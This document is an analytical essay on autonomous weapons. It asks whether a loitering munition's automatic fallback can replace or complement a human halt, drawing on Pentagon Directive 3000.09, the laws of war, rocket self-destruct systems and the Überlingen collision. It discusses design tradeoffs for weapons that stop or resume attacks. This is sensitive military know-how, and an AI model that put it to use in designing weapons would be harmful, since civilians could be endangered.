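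It is less clear which decisions were automated. Help Net Security reports that the operators programmed the drone to fly towards the area and that its onboard AI selected the specific target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it exploded near sheltering civilians after failing to clear a building. Both accounts could be true if the operators specified a type of target and the software selected one target of that type. But if the drone hit the building by accident, the deaths resulted at least partly from a navigation failure, which a monitor measuring height and distance might have prevented.

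If a drone like this had to wait for a person after an anomaly, the halt would amount to a permanent abort, because no one could tell it to continue. An army that didn't want to lose the attack would be tempted to let the software end the halt itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone operates behind enemy lines under jamming, people can't verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. They might then never learn of the anomaly, and could launch the next drone with the same fault.

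### Context, doubt and refusal

People can use information that nobody thought to give the software. The British board believed that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly despite its broken IFF. They might have heard, for example, that a pair of friendly jets was due back. But the crew lacked that picture because their communications equipment was missing, so having a person at the controls does not guarantee that they will have the context they need.

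Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement, though he describes a case in which his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he doesn't want a machine to make the decision. In his view, a soldier can ask whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

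The example shows how hard that judgement is more than how well people exercise it. Ramos had several sources that agreed, as the Patriot stations did before the second shootdown, and he was also wrong. He suggests that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where there is less clutter than on the ground, but both Patriot accidents happened in the air. His stronger point may be that he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, so his superiors knew something had gone wrong and whom to ask about it.

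A person can also refuse to fire. On the day the Vincennes fired at Flight 655, the captain of the frigate USS Sides had the same radar data but did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. But refusing can be a mistake. Fourteen months earlier, the captain of another frigate, USS Stark, had decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had been watching for an hour. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then gave its captains in the region more freedom to shoot.

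Investigators can count the aircraft that crews shot down by mistake, but there are few records of crews correctly holding fire. The USS Sides is an exception because its crew's decision was recorded after another ship fired at the same aircraft. Since such records are rare, accident reports probably make crews' judgement look worse than it is. A fair measure would need records of every halt and refusal, including the correct ones.

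## What do law and military policy require when an engagement goes wrong?

US military policy lets designers choose whether an autonomous weapon that can't finish an attack as planned stops automatically or waits for a human decision. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The laws of war contain a separate duty to call off certain attacks. That duty depends on different facts, and lawyers and governments disagree about whether a machine can carry it out.

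### What the "or" allows

If a drone can't reach its target without leaving its mapped area, whether an automatic reversion satisfies the directive depends on what the drone does next.

| Response | Does it meet the clause? |
|---|---|
| Disarm and fly home | Yes, because the engagement is over |
| Circle until an operator answers | Yes, if it never continues without an answer |
| Circle, then resume the attack automatically | Probably not |
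| Let a simpler, verified controller finish the attack | Only if that controller can keep to the limits |

Automatic resumption is the hardest case to judge, because the directive doesn't define an engagement. It seems more natural to treat both approaches to the truck as one engagement than as two, which would require an operator's input before the drone resumed. A designer could argue instead that the drone ended one engagement when it broke off and began another when it selected the same truck again, so a Simplex system with an automatic return switch would comply. But then any weapon could resume without an operator's input after breaking off for a second, and the second half of the clause would have almost no effect.

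A weapon without a radio link can't obtain input, so it can comply with the directive only by terminating the engagement. The directive in effect requires such weapons to stop automatically, but it doesn't prohibit them.

The clause also applies only when a weapon can't keep to its limits of time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If a drone's vision model mistakes refugees for soldiers while the drone is within its time limit and area, the clause may not apply. A commander could add a constraint about civilians, but the monitor would then need a way to detect them.

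The directive's definition of a failure is much wider and includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. But it requires designers only to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It has no general rule that a weapon must stop or seek human input after a failure.

By definition, the operators of supervised weapons must also be able to terminate an engagement, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An automatic fallback can't replace that ability, because under the definition, operators must have it. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify whether a person or a machine should do this, and they don't mention re-authorization.

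The directive also limits how engineers can retrain a network behind a verified monitor. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Engineers could argue that a short test is enough because retraining the network can't weaken a separate monitor and fallback. That argument would be weaker if the new algorithm differed substantially from the one senior officials had approved, because the weapon might then need a new senior review.

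### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive already offered the same choice in different words. Weapons had to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with commanders' intentions, or "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing". The 2023 version added area and other constraints to the time limit.

The 2023 directive also replaced "seek" with "obtain", which could matter a good deal under jamming. If a drone requested input and received no reply, its designers could have argued that the 2012 wording let it continue because it had sought input, but the 2023 wording requires an answer. Dropping the word "human" made no difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

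The 2023 directive, however, omits a 2012 rule on lost communications. The department had required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed, they would not select and attack targets that an authorized person hadn't already chosen. A weapon meant to choose its own targets when the link fails would still count as autonomous and would normally need senior review. But the old rule also covered weapons that did so because of a design fault, and that case now falls only under the general duty to minimize failures.

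The 2023 version also added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, as long as the weapons target materiel, such as missiles or drones. Holding fire is less dangerous on an uncrewed vessel than on the crewed ship in the earlier example, because a missile would kill nobody on board. A human halt would therefore be easier to justify there, but the directive doesn't require one.

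Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy and co-wrote the survey on automation bias, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair for most of the text, but the change from "seek" to "obtain" could determine what a jammed weapon is allowed to do.

### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

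On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time.

There was no public sign of a new version by early December, and the 2023 text remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the revision private, so it's unclear whether the clause will survive the revision or already has.

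The memorandum doesn't mention the clause, but its definitions suggest what a revision might emphasize. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a definition that either an automatic monitor or a person with a stop button could meet. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. Runtime assurance usually gives up some performance in those conditions to stay safe, but a fallback that kept part of a weapon's function, such as a simpler firing rule, might satisfy both aims.

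The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. An enemy who can provoke a reversion or a human halt can do this to some extent. If the Pentagon applied this requirement strictly, designers would have a reason to make weapons stop less often.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that he had received no reply about a week later.

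The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but with senior approval it also permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises, so a person's judgement may come entirely before launch. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed a similar position to the directive, but the text doesn't support that claim in the usual sense of the phrase.

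The Senate's version of the annual defence bill uses similar language. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, but it doesn't specify what that judgment involves. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If those reports covered halts as well as mistaken attacks, they could provide some of the missing evidence about how well people make these decisions.

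CSIS wants the revision to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. This would matter for a halt if one drone's monitor detected a fault and sent it home, but the command software immediately assigned another drone to the same truck. The first drone would have terminated its engagement, but the attack would continue, and the halt would achieve very little if the fault was in the command software. CSIS reads the directive's existing definition as broad enough in principle to include such software, but argues that people still apply it mainly to the munition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions, but not for replacing them.

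The directive has become more important because the Pentagon wants its suppliers to impose fewer limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't restrict such uses by contract, the limits have to come from law and the military's own rules.

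Practice may fall short of those rules. The directive requires a monitoring regime before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for use. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, ten projects out of more than 300, and not all of them were weapons. But without such monitoring, an army might not learn that a fallback was stopping its weapons too often, or failing to stop them.

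The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new autonomous warfare command to reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This duty applies whatever limits the commander has set.

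A drone can therefore comply with the directive's clause during an attack that the article requires someone to stop. Suppose a drone reaches a truck inside its area and before its deadline, and its operator then sees refugees climbing out. Under the article, the operator must call off the attack, even though the clause doesn't require the drone to break off.

The article doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, although the preceding paragraph of the protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross interpreted the duty as applying primarily to those who carry out an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, but the committee considers the duty part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol.

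One argument for letting a machine carry out the duty is that the article requires the attack to stop but does not prescribe how. If a sensor detects a bus beside the target and the weapon turns away, the passengers are as safe as if an operator had pressed a button. The machine may also be the only thing that can react in the last two seconds.

Critics can reply that a fact has to become apparent to someone, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires human judgement. A monitor can't measure the advantage of destroying a bridge. It could avoid the comparison by aborting whenever anything resembling a civilian came within 100 metres. That would stop many lawful attacks, but the article doesn't prohibit this.

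The law seems easier to reconcile with an automatic stop than with an automatic restart. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If a bus has stopped beside the truck and driven away, some passengers may have stayed behind, and a return switch that checks only whether the bus has gone would not detect them. A commander might argue, however, that the checks before launch already covered both the stop and the restart.

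The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons. The Red Cross agrees that people remain responsible, so they mainly disagree about what people may leave to a machine. In the American view, a commander can comply by using a weapon with suitable automatic functions in suitable circumstances. The Red Cross wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene while it operates.

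Nobody can recall a loitering munition that has no radio link. The same is true of an artillery shell, and its use isn't unlawful for that reason alone. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place someone chose, whereas a loitering munition may search for 40 minutes and choose its own target, and much more can change in that time. A military could also avoid learning inconvenient facts by building weapons that never report any. The treaty's duties to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, count against doing so.

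### What governments and the Red Cross want

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 2023 the group agreed on measures that include training operators and limiting a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Runtime assurance could help enforce several of those limits, but it couldn't establish that the commander had chosen them well. In November 2026 states agreed on a mandate for two more years.

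In 2021, the Red Cross recommended stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. The ban would cover a sentry gun that selected and shot people, however reliable its safe mode was. For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommended limits on targets, time, area and situations of use, together with effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". An automatic fallback could support intervention and deactivation, but it wouldn't provide the human supervision.

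The United States has long preferred non-binding commitments to a new treaty. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it described self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as ways autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. The political declaration it launched in 2023 calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Its wording, like that of the Pentagon's ethical principles, would allow either a person or a machine to do this.

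Russia also opposes a new treaty and says existing law is sufficient. In December 2024 it was one of three states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. The United States voted for the resolution, which didn't commit its supporters to a treaty.

Many of the states that want a treaty, including Austria, favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, and they generally want the law to require meaningful human control. Whether a weapon that stopped after an anomaly could lawfully resume on its own would depend on when the treaty required that control. If control before launch were enough, a well-chosen area and a verified fallback might satisfy the requirement. If the treaty required control throughout an attack, a weapon that resumed without human approval would probably violate it.

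## Can automatic reversion replace a human halt, or only work alongside one?

A human halt combines four tasks: stopping the weapon, keeping it in a safe condition, finding out what went wrong and deciding whether the attack may resume. Machines do some of these tasks better than people and can barely do others, so an army could automate part of a halt and leave the rest to a supervisor.

| Task | What a machine can do | What it leaves to people |
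|---|---|---|
| Stop | Detect that a measurable limit is at risk and switch to the fallback at once | Noticing dangers that no sensor measures |
| Hold | Circle, land or lock a barrel while fuel and the enemy allow | Choosing beforehand where a stopped weapon will do least harm |
| Find out what went wrong | Record data and run self-tests for known faults | Explaining a fault nobody expected |
| Decide whether to resume | Check that the measurements are back within limits | Establishing that the attack is still justified |

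This division is an inference from how monitors work. Space launch and air traffic control provide some evidence about what happens when people share similar tasks with a machine.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

Large rockets carry explosives so that a safety officer can destroy them if they head for a town. For decades the officer sat on the ground, watched tracking data and sent the command by radio. On 19 February 2017, a Falcon 9 flew from Florida with an onboard computer that could give the command itself. This was the system's first operational use, according to Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*. The computer uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to check the rocket's flight against rules that safety analysts load before launch.

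Speed was one reason for the change. Brian Hall, a NASA official, told O'Callaghan of Aerospace America that an operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. The onboard computer also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon, beyond the reach of ground antennas. Cost and convenience mattered too. Reconfiguring the ground equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports that the Air Force wanted Cape Canaveral to be ready for 48 launches a year, about three times its recent average.

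The Air Force kept its existing reliability requirements. Before the 2017 launch, the system flew several times in shadow mode, computing its decisions while people kept control of the explosives. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that a similar unit, developed by a company with NASA's help, took four years instead of the expected one and needed hundreds of mandatory tests. US test ranges expect the parts of a termination system to be 99.9 per cent reliable, with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show that by testing alone.

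Human officers had failed to destroy dangerous rockets and had also destroyed rockets unnecessarily. In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course and crashed near a village, killing six people according to the official count, though the true toll was perhaps in the hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China had decided not to destroy it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed an Electron rocket after losing contact with it. Its maker later found that the data loss came from a programming error in ground equipment, which an onboard system would not have needed.

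An automatic system can also decide within milliseconds and still fail to stop a vehicle promptly. In April 2023, the computer on SpaceX's Starship gave the destruct command and the detonators fired, but the explosives were too weak to break up the rocket at once, and it tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds.

Japan's Kairos rocket destroyed itself 68.8 seconds into its third flight, on 5 March 2026, though it was working and on course. Its safety system has two channels. If one fails, the other ends the flight at once, because a second failure would leave no way to destroy the rocket, according to Mynavi News' *3度目の挑戦も成功ならず、自律飛行安全システムに問題発生の可能性*. Static electricity had probably made the communications software in one channel restart. The restart worked as designed, but the system ordered the destruction before the connection came back, according to Mynavi News' *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か*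 (2026). The maker, Space One, had used an identical safety system on the previous flight without this failure.

In Simplex terms, the Kairos monitor reverted by design because it could no longer rely on its fallback. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that termination systems for uncrewed rockets are generally designed to destroy the rocket rather than do nothing when something is wrong. For crewed rockets, NASA requires that no single fault can destroy the vehicle, and designers must consider whether people should be able to override the system. The right response to a faulty monitor therefore depends on whom an unnecessary stop would hurt, which for a weapon could be the soldiers it was supporting.

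The rocket precedent supports automating the stop, but it is little evidence for automating the safe hold or the decision to resume, because a destroyed rocket doesn't need to be held safely and never resumes. People still investigate the failure and decide when the next rocket flies. sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) reports that Space One took nearly six months to explain the Kairos failure, with help from outside experts and tests in which engineers applied static electricity to the communications line. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave SpaceX 63 corrective actions to complete before Starship could fly again.

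A supervisor deciding about a circling drone needs an answer much faster than Space One did, and a self-test might provide one. But a self-test on the Kairos channel after its restart would probably have found no fault, because the connection normally came back. Resuming would have been right in that case, but the test could also have found no fault if the cause had been a damaged cable that worked intermittently.

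### Whom to obey at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, records 71 deaths. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but the air traffic controller had told them to descend. They followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

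The rules on conflicting instructions were not clear enough. In a letter to governments, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2002), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, quoted its 1997 training guidance that pilots in this situation "should follow the RA", the resolution advisory that TCAS gives. However, Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that ICAO's regulations did not cover this, whereas American rules were clear. A Russian transport official quoted by DW said the decision was up to the pilot. The German investigators found that ambiguities in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

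There had been a warning. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board had nearly collided in very similar circumstances.

In 2003, ICAO changed its flight procedures to stress that pilots should follow the advisory and never manoeuvre against it. A new standard on airlines' procedures and training for the system applied from 27 November that year (ICAO, 2003). European operating rules now require crews to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to climb or descend. The advisory takes priority mainly because the aircraft's system updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar, according to FlightGlobal.

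The machine's priority has limits. CAAM, Malaysia's aviation regulator, tells pilots to follow the advisory unless that would endanger the aircraft, and to put stall and ground-proximity warnings first. ICAO's amended procedures also left pilots their "best judgement and full authority". Once a pilot reports manoeuvring in response to TCAS, the controller may pass on information about other traffic but must not try to change the flight path. When the danger has passed, the pilot returns to the controller's clearance.

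A weapon's designers could borrow this arrangement. While the weapon is close to a measurable limit, the monitor's order to break off would override a supervisor's order to continue. Once the weapon is clear of the limit, the supervisor would decide what happens next. An order to stop from either of them would always override an order to attack. The reason for trusting TCAS is that a machine can measure distances and speeds better than a person can, and that reason doesn't extend to identifying who is in a truck.

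Überlingen also shows that two sensible safety orders can be dangerous together. A monitor might send a drone up to avoid another drone while the drone's supervisor orders it down. An airliner's crew can weigh conflicting instructions, but an uncrewed weapon needs the priority rule in its software. The supervisor also needs to know what the monitor has done. FlightGlobal reports that the German investigators recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. NASA researchers have built something similar for small drones. In a design Ancel (2022) describes, the onboard monitor can change the autopilot's mode itself and reports its observations and decisions to the remote operator.

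### Three designs and two trucks

An army could combine a monitor and a supervisor in at least three ways.

- **Automatic return.** The machine stops the attack and resumes it when its measurements are back to normal.
- **Human return.** The machine stops the attack, and only a person can let it resume.
- **Ask first.** The weapon continues while a person decides, and reverts if no answer comes in time.

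Suppose a loitering munition is flying at 20 m/s towards a truck full of soldiers 1,200 metres away, which it will reach in 60 seconds. A similar truck carrying refugees is driving nearby. Smoke hides both for five seconds, and the targeting software loses its target. When the smoke clears, it locks onto one of the trucks, but either could have reached that spot. The monitor can detect that the software has a steady target, but not which truck it is.

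The times below are assumptions. Automatic return waits until the target has been steady for 10 seconds, so the attack resumes at 15 seconds. A supervisor with a working link compares the images from before and after the smoke and answers correctly at 30 seconds. The last safe moment to turn away is 10 seconds before impact. When the munition reverts, it circles about 1,200 metres from the trucks, so a resumed attack takes another 60 seconds. It has enough charge to circle for 10 minutes and still fly home.

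| Design | Working link, soldiers' truck | Working link, refugees' truck | No link, either truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic return | Hits at 75 s | Hits at 75 s unless the supervisor aborts by 65 s | Hits at 75 s |
| Human return | Hits at 90 s | Does not resume | Circles for up to 10 minutes, then flies home |
| Ask first | Hits at 60 s | Breaks off at 30 s, 600 m away | Breaks off at 50 s, 200 m away, and flies home |

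With a working link and a careful supervisor, all three designs can spare the refugees. If the supervisor is busy and doesn't respond, the attack goes ahead under automatic return but ends under the other two designs. If the supervisor approves every request without looking, the weapon hits the refugees at 90 seconds under human return and at 60 seconds under ask first, so both designs still depend on the supervisor's care.

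Without a link, if the software picks the wrong truck one time in ten, 100 such incidents under automatic return would destroy 90 trucks of soldiers and 10 of refugees, while the other designs would destroy none. Better tracking could improve the ratio, but the monitor can't distinguish the correct attacks from the mistaken ones. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 probably rules out automatic return here if both approaches to the truck count as one engagement.

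The "ask first" design is the quickest when the alarm is false, but it leaves the suspect software in control for up to 50 seconds. That may be acceptable when the doubt is about the target. It isn't acceptable when the munition is about to leave its area, because the fallback might no longer have room to turn back. It also doesn't help if the anomaly occurs 8 seconds before impact, because the deadline for an answer has already passed. The munition would then have to turn away at once, and it might be too late to do so.

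Ask first also needs more supervisors than human return. Suppose smoke drifts across a district and 20 munitions lose their targets at once. Under human return, a supervisor who takes 30 seconds over each could answer all 20 in 10 minutes. Under ask first, the same supervisor could answer only one before the 50-second deadline, and the other 19 would revert.

Designers could combine the two. The munition would revert immediately if it came close to a measurable limit. If the target was in doubt and there was time, it would first request a human decision, then revert and wait if no answer came. A human could still re-authorize the attack later. This was not possible with the Kairos rocket, because its connection could only come back after the rocket was gone.

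Combining automatic reversion with a human halt doesn't require exotic hardware. Ancel et al. tested drones that could carry out an emergency response either automatically or when a pilot stepped in. Those tests concerned the hazards of flying over a city, so they are evidence that the switching works, but not that a supervisor would choose the right target.

### Speed, lost links and consistency

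Robert Cabana, a former astronaut who directed NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued for automatic termination on rockets. He told Spaceflight Now that a human officer may destroy a rocket near the edge of its permitted corridor when the guidance system is already steering it back. He said an automatic system can check often enough to detect the correction and wait. He thought automatic termination, done correctly, is "safer (and) more reliable than having a human in the loop".

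The same advantage should carry over to weapons wherever the limit can be measured, as it was for the drone near its boundary. But Cabana's argument is about when to stop, and it doesn't show that a machine should decide when to resume. Resuming quickly matters for a ship under missile attack, which can lose most of its chances to fire in 20 seconds. It matters much less for a munition that can circle for 10 minutes, unless the target is about to disappear.

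Lost links are a better argument for replacement, because an onboard monitor can stop a weapon that no supervisor can reach. After a halt with no link, an army has to choose between losing the attack and letting software resume it. Under both "human return" and "ask first", silence is a reason to stop, which will sometimes end a mission that was going well, as the New Zealand officer mistakenly did. Soldiers who were waiting for the munition could die as a result.

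Automatic systems also apply their rules more consistently than people do. The officials who reportedly spared their launch buildings in 1996 considered something that an automatic system would have ignored unless someone had written it into the rules. But automatic systems also repeat the same errors. Every Kairos rocket with the same software would be vulnerable to the same kind of static, whereas two safety officers might have reacted differently. Space One now plans to remove the static, make the equipment less sensitive to it and change the software so that a restart doesn't end the flight.

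### Judgement and responsibility

The Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene in time, and Ramos, the former Ranger officer, wants people to keep the decision to kill. Their argument applies most strongly to resuming an attack, because someone then has to judge the target again. The rocket precedent offers only a little support. A Mynavi News journalist speculates that human officers might have let the first Kairos rocket continue in 2024, and that it might have succeeded. But the first-stage motor was underperforming and the flight ended seconds after liftoff, according to SpaceNews' *Third Kairos launch fails*, so an officer would barely have had time to judge anything.

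People were still responsible for the automatic system used on the rocket ranges, though critics also worry that nobody will be responsible for what automatic systems do. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the Air Force wing in charge of the 2017 launch, told O'Callaghan, "If there had been an anomaly, I was the one who approved it." The wing's chief engineer said his staff still wrote the safety rules but now did more of the work before launch.

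A commander could take responsibility for an automatic return switch in the same way, but would know much less about what it would do. Monteith approved one flight along a planned path, and everyone agreed that the rocket should not hit a town. A commander who approves a return switch for a month of fighting is approving attacks on vehicles that nobody has seen yet. It may still be clear whom to blame after a mistake, but that doesn't help anyone prevent it.

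The risk that an enemy will deliberately trigger a reversion is at least as strong an objection to human halts as to automatic fallbacks. But if the enemy is using decoys to make the targeting software misidentify targets, switching back automatically from the fallback returns control to software that may still be making those errors.

### Would a good fallback make commanders less careful?

A commander who trusts the fallback may assign fewer supervisors, fly more missions or use weapons closer to civilians. Suppose one mission in 1,000 ends in a mistaken attack, and a fallback cuts that to one in 5,000. If the commander then flies ten times as many missions, the number of mistaken attacks doubles, even though each mission is safer. These numbers are hypothetical, and the extra missions might replace artillery that would have killed more people, but a proof about one weapon does not establish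 how many of them an army will use.

Rocket launches offer some evidence that automation changes how people work. The Air Force openly wanted fewer people at consoles and more launches. By 2023, SpaceX was launching once or twice a week, and Burton Catledge, a retired colonel whose company serves the launch industry, told O'Callaghan that this pace would be very difficult without automatic termination. None of this shows that anyone became careless. The system took over the officers' task, and the safety rules stayed in force.

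Herman also quotes an Air Force major who said the full savings would come only when every user of the ranges had switched. Once they have, there is little reason to keep the old radio equipment and the officers trained to use it. An army that introduced a fallback to back up its supervisors could reach the same point without deciding to abolish human halts. It would cut a few supervisors each year because the fallback had worked, until those left had too many weapons to watch.

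An army could guard against this by fixing the number of weapons per supervisor before it sees the savings, and by testing whether supervisors still catch planted faults. It could also copy the shadow flights by having an automatic return switch record what it would have done after each halt, while a person made the real decision. If the switch would often have resumed attacks that later proved to be mistakes, the army would find out before anyone relied on it. This test would take a long time where halts are rare, and it would sometimes be inconclusive because investigators can't always find out who was in a truck.

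### Two forces reacting at machine speed

When two rival forces both use automated defences, one side's reversion affects what the other does. There is little direct evidence about this, so the reasoning below uses an invented case.

Suppose Red's system fires one shot at Blue by mistake, and each side's system answers every volley half a second later with twice as many shots. After three seconds, the earliest that a supervisor who needs three to five seconds could act, the two sides have fired 127 shots. Now suppose Blue's monitor switches to holding fire whenever a reply would exceed four shots. Red fires one, Blue two and Red four. Blue's next reply would be eight, so Blue holds fire, and the exchange ends after seven shots because Red's system has nothing to answer.

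That works because Red's system was only reacting. If Red's commanders had planned an attack, Blue's reversion would leave its forces undefended just as the attack began. Blue's monitor counts five incoming shots in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If Red knows the limit, it can also fire just enough shots to stop Blue's guns before the real attack.

The best compromise may be a partial fallback in which Blue keeps shooting down incoming missiles but stops firing at Red's launchers. Red's system would then have less to react to, and Blue would keep some protection. However, Red's radar might misidentify an interceptor as an attacking missile, much as Patriot misidentified friendly jets as missiles.

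The return switch also matters here. If both systems resume after ten quiet seconds, whatever started the exchange may start it again, and the two armies could repeat it, much as a controller can switch back and forth at the edge of its recoverable set. If both sides required a person to order the return, officers would have time to find out that the first shot was a mistake and perhaps to tell the other side. But if only Blue waits for a person, Red's weapons will be ready first. Each side therefore has a reason to choose automatic return, even if both would be safer without it.

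TCAS avoids this kind of problem between aircraft because both follow a common standard. Even that failed at Überlingen, when one crew followed a different instruction. Rival armies could agree that their weapons won't resume without a person's approval after an exchange of fire. But each would have to trust that the other hadn't changed its software, because a paused weapon that needs approval to resume looks the same from outside as one that will resume after ten seconds.
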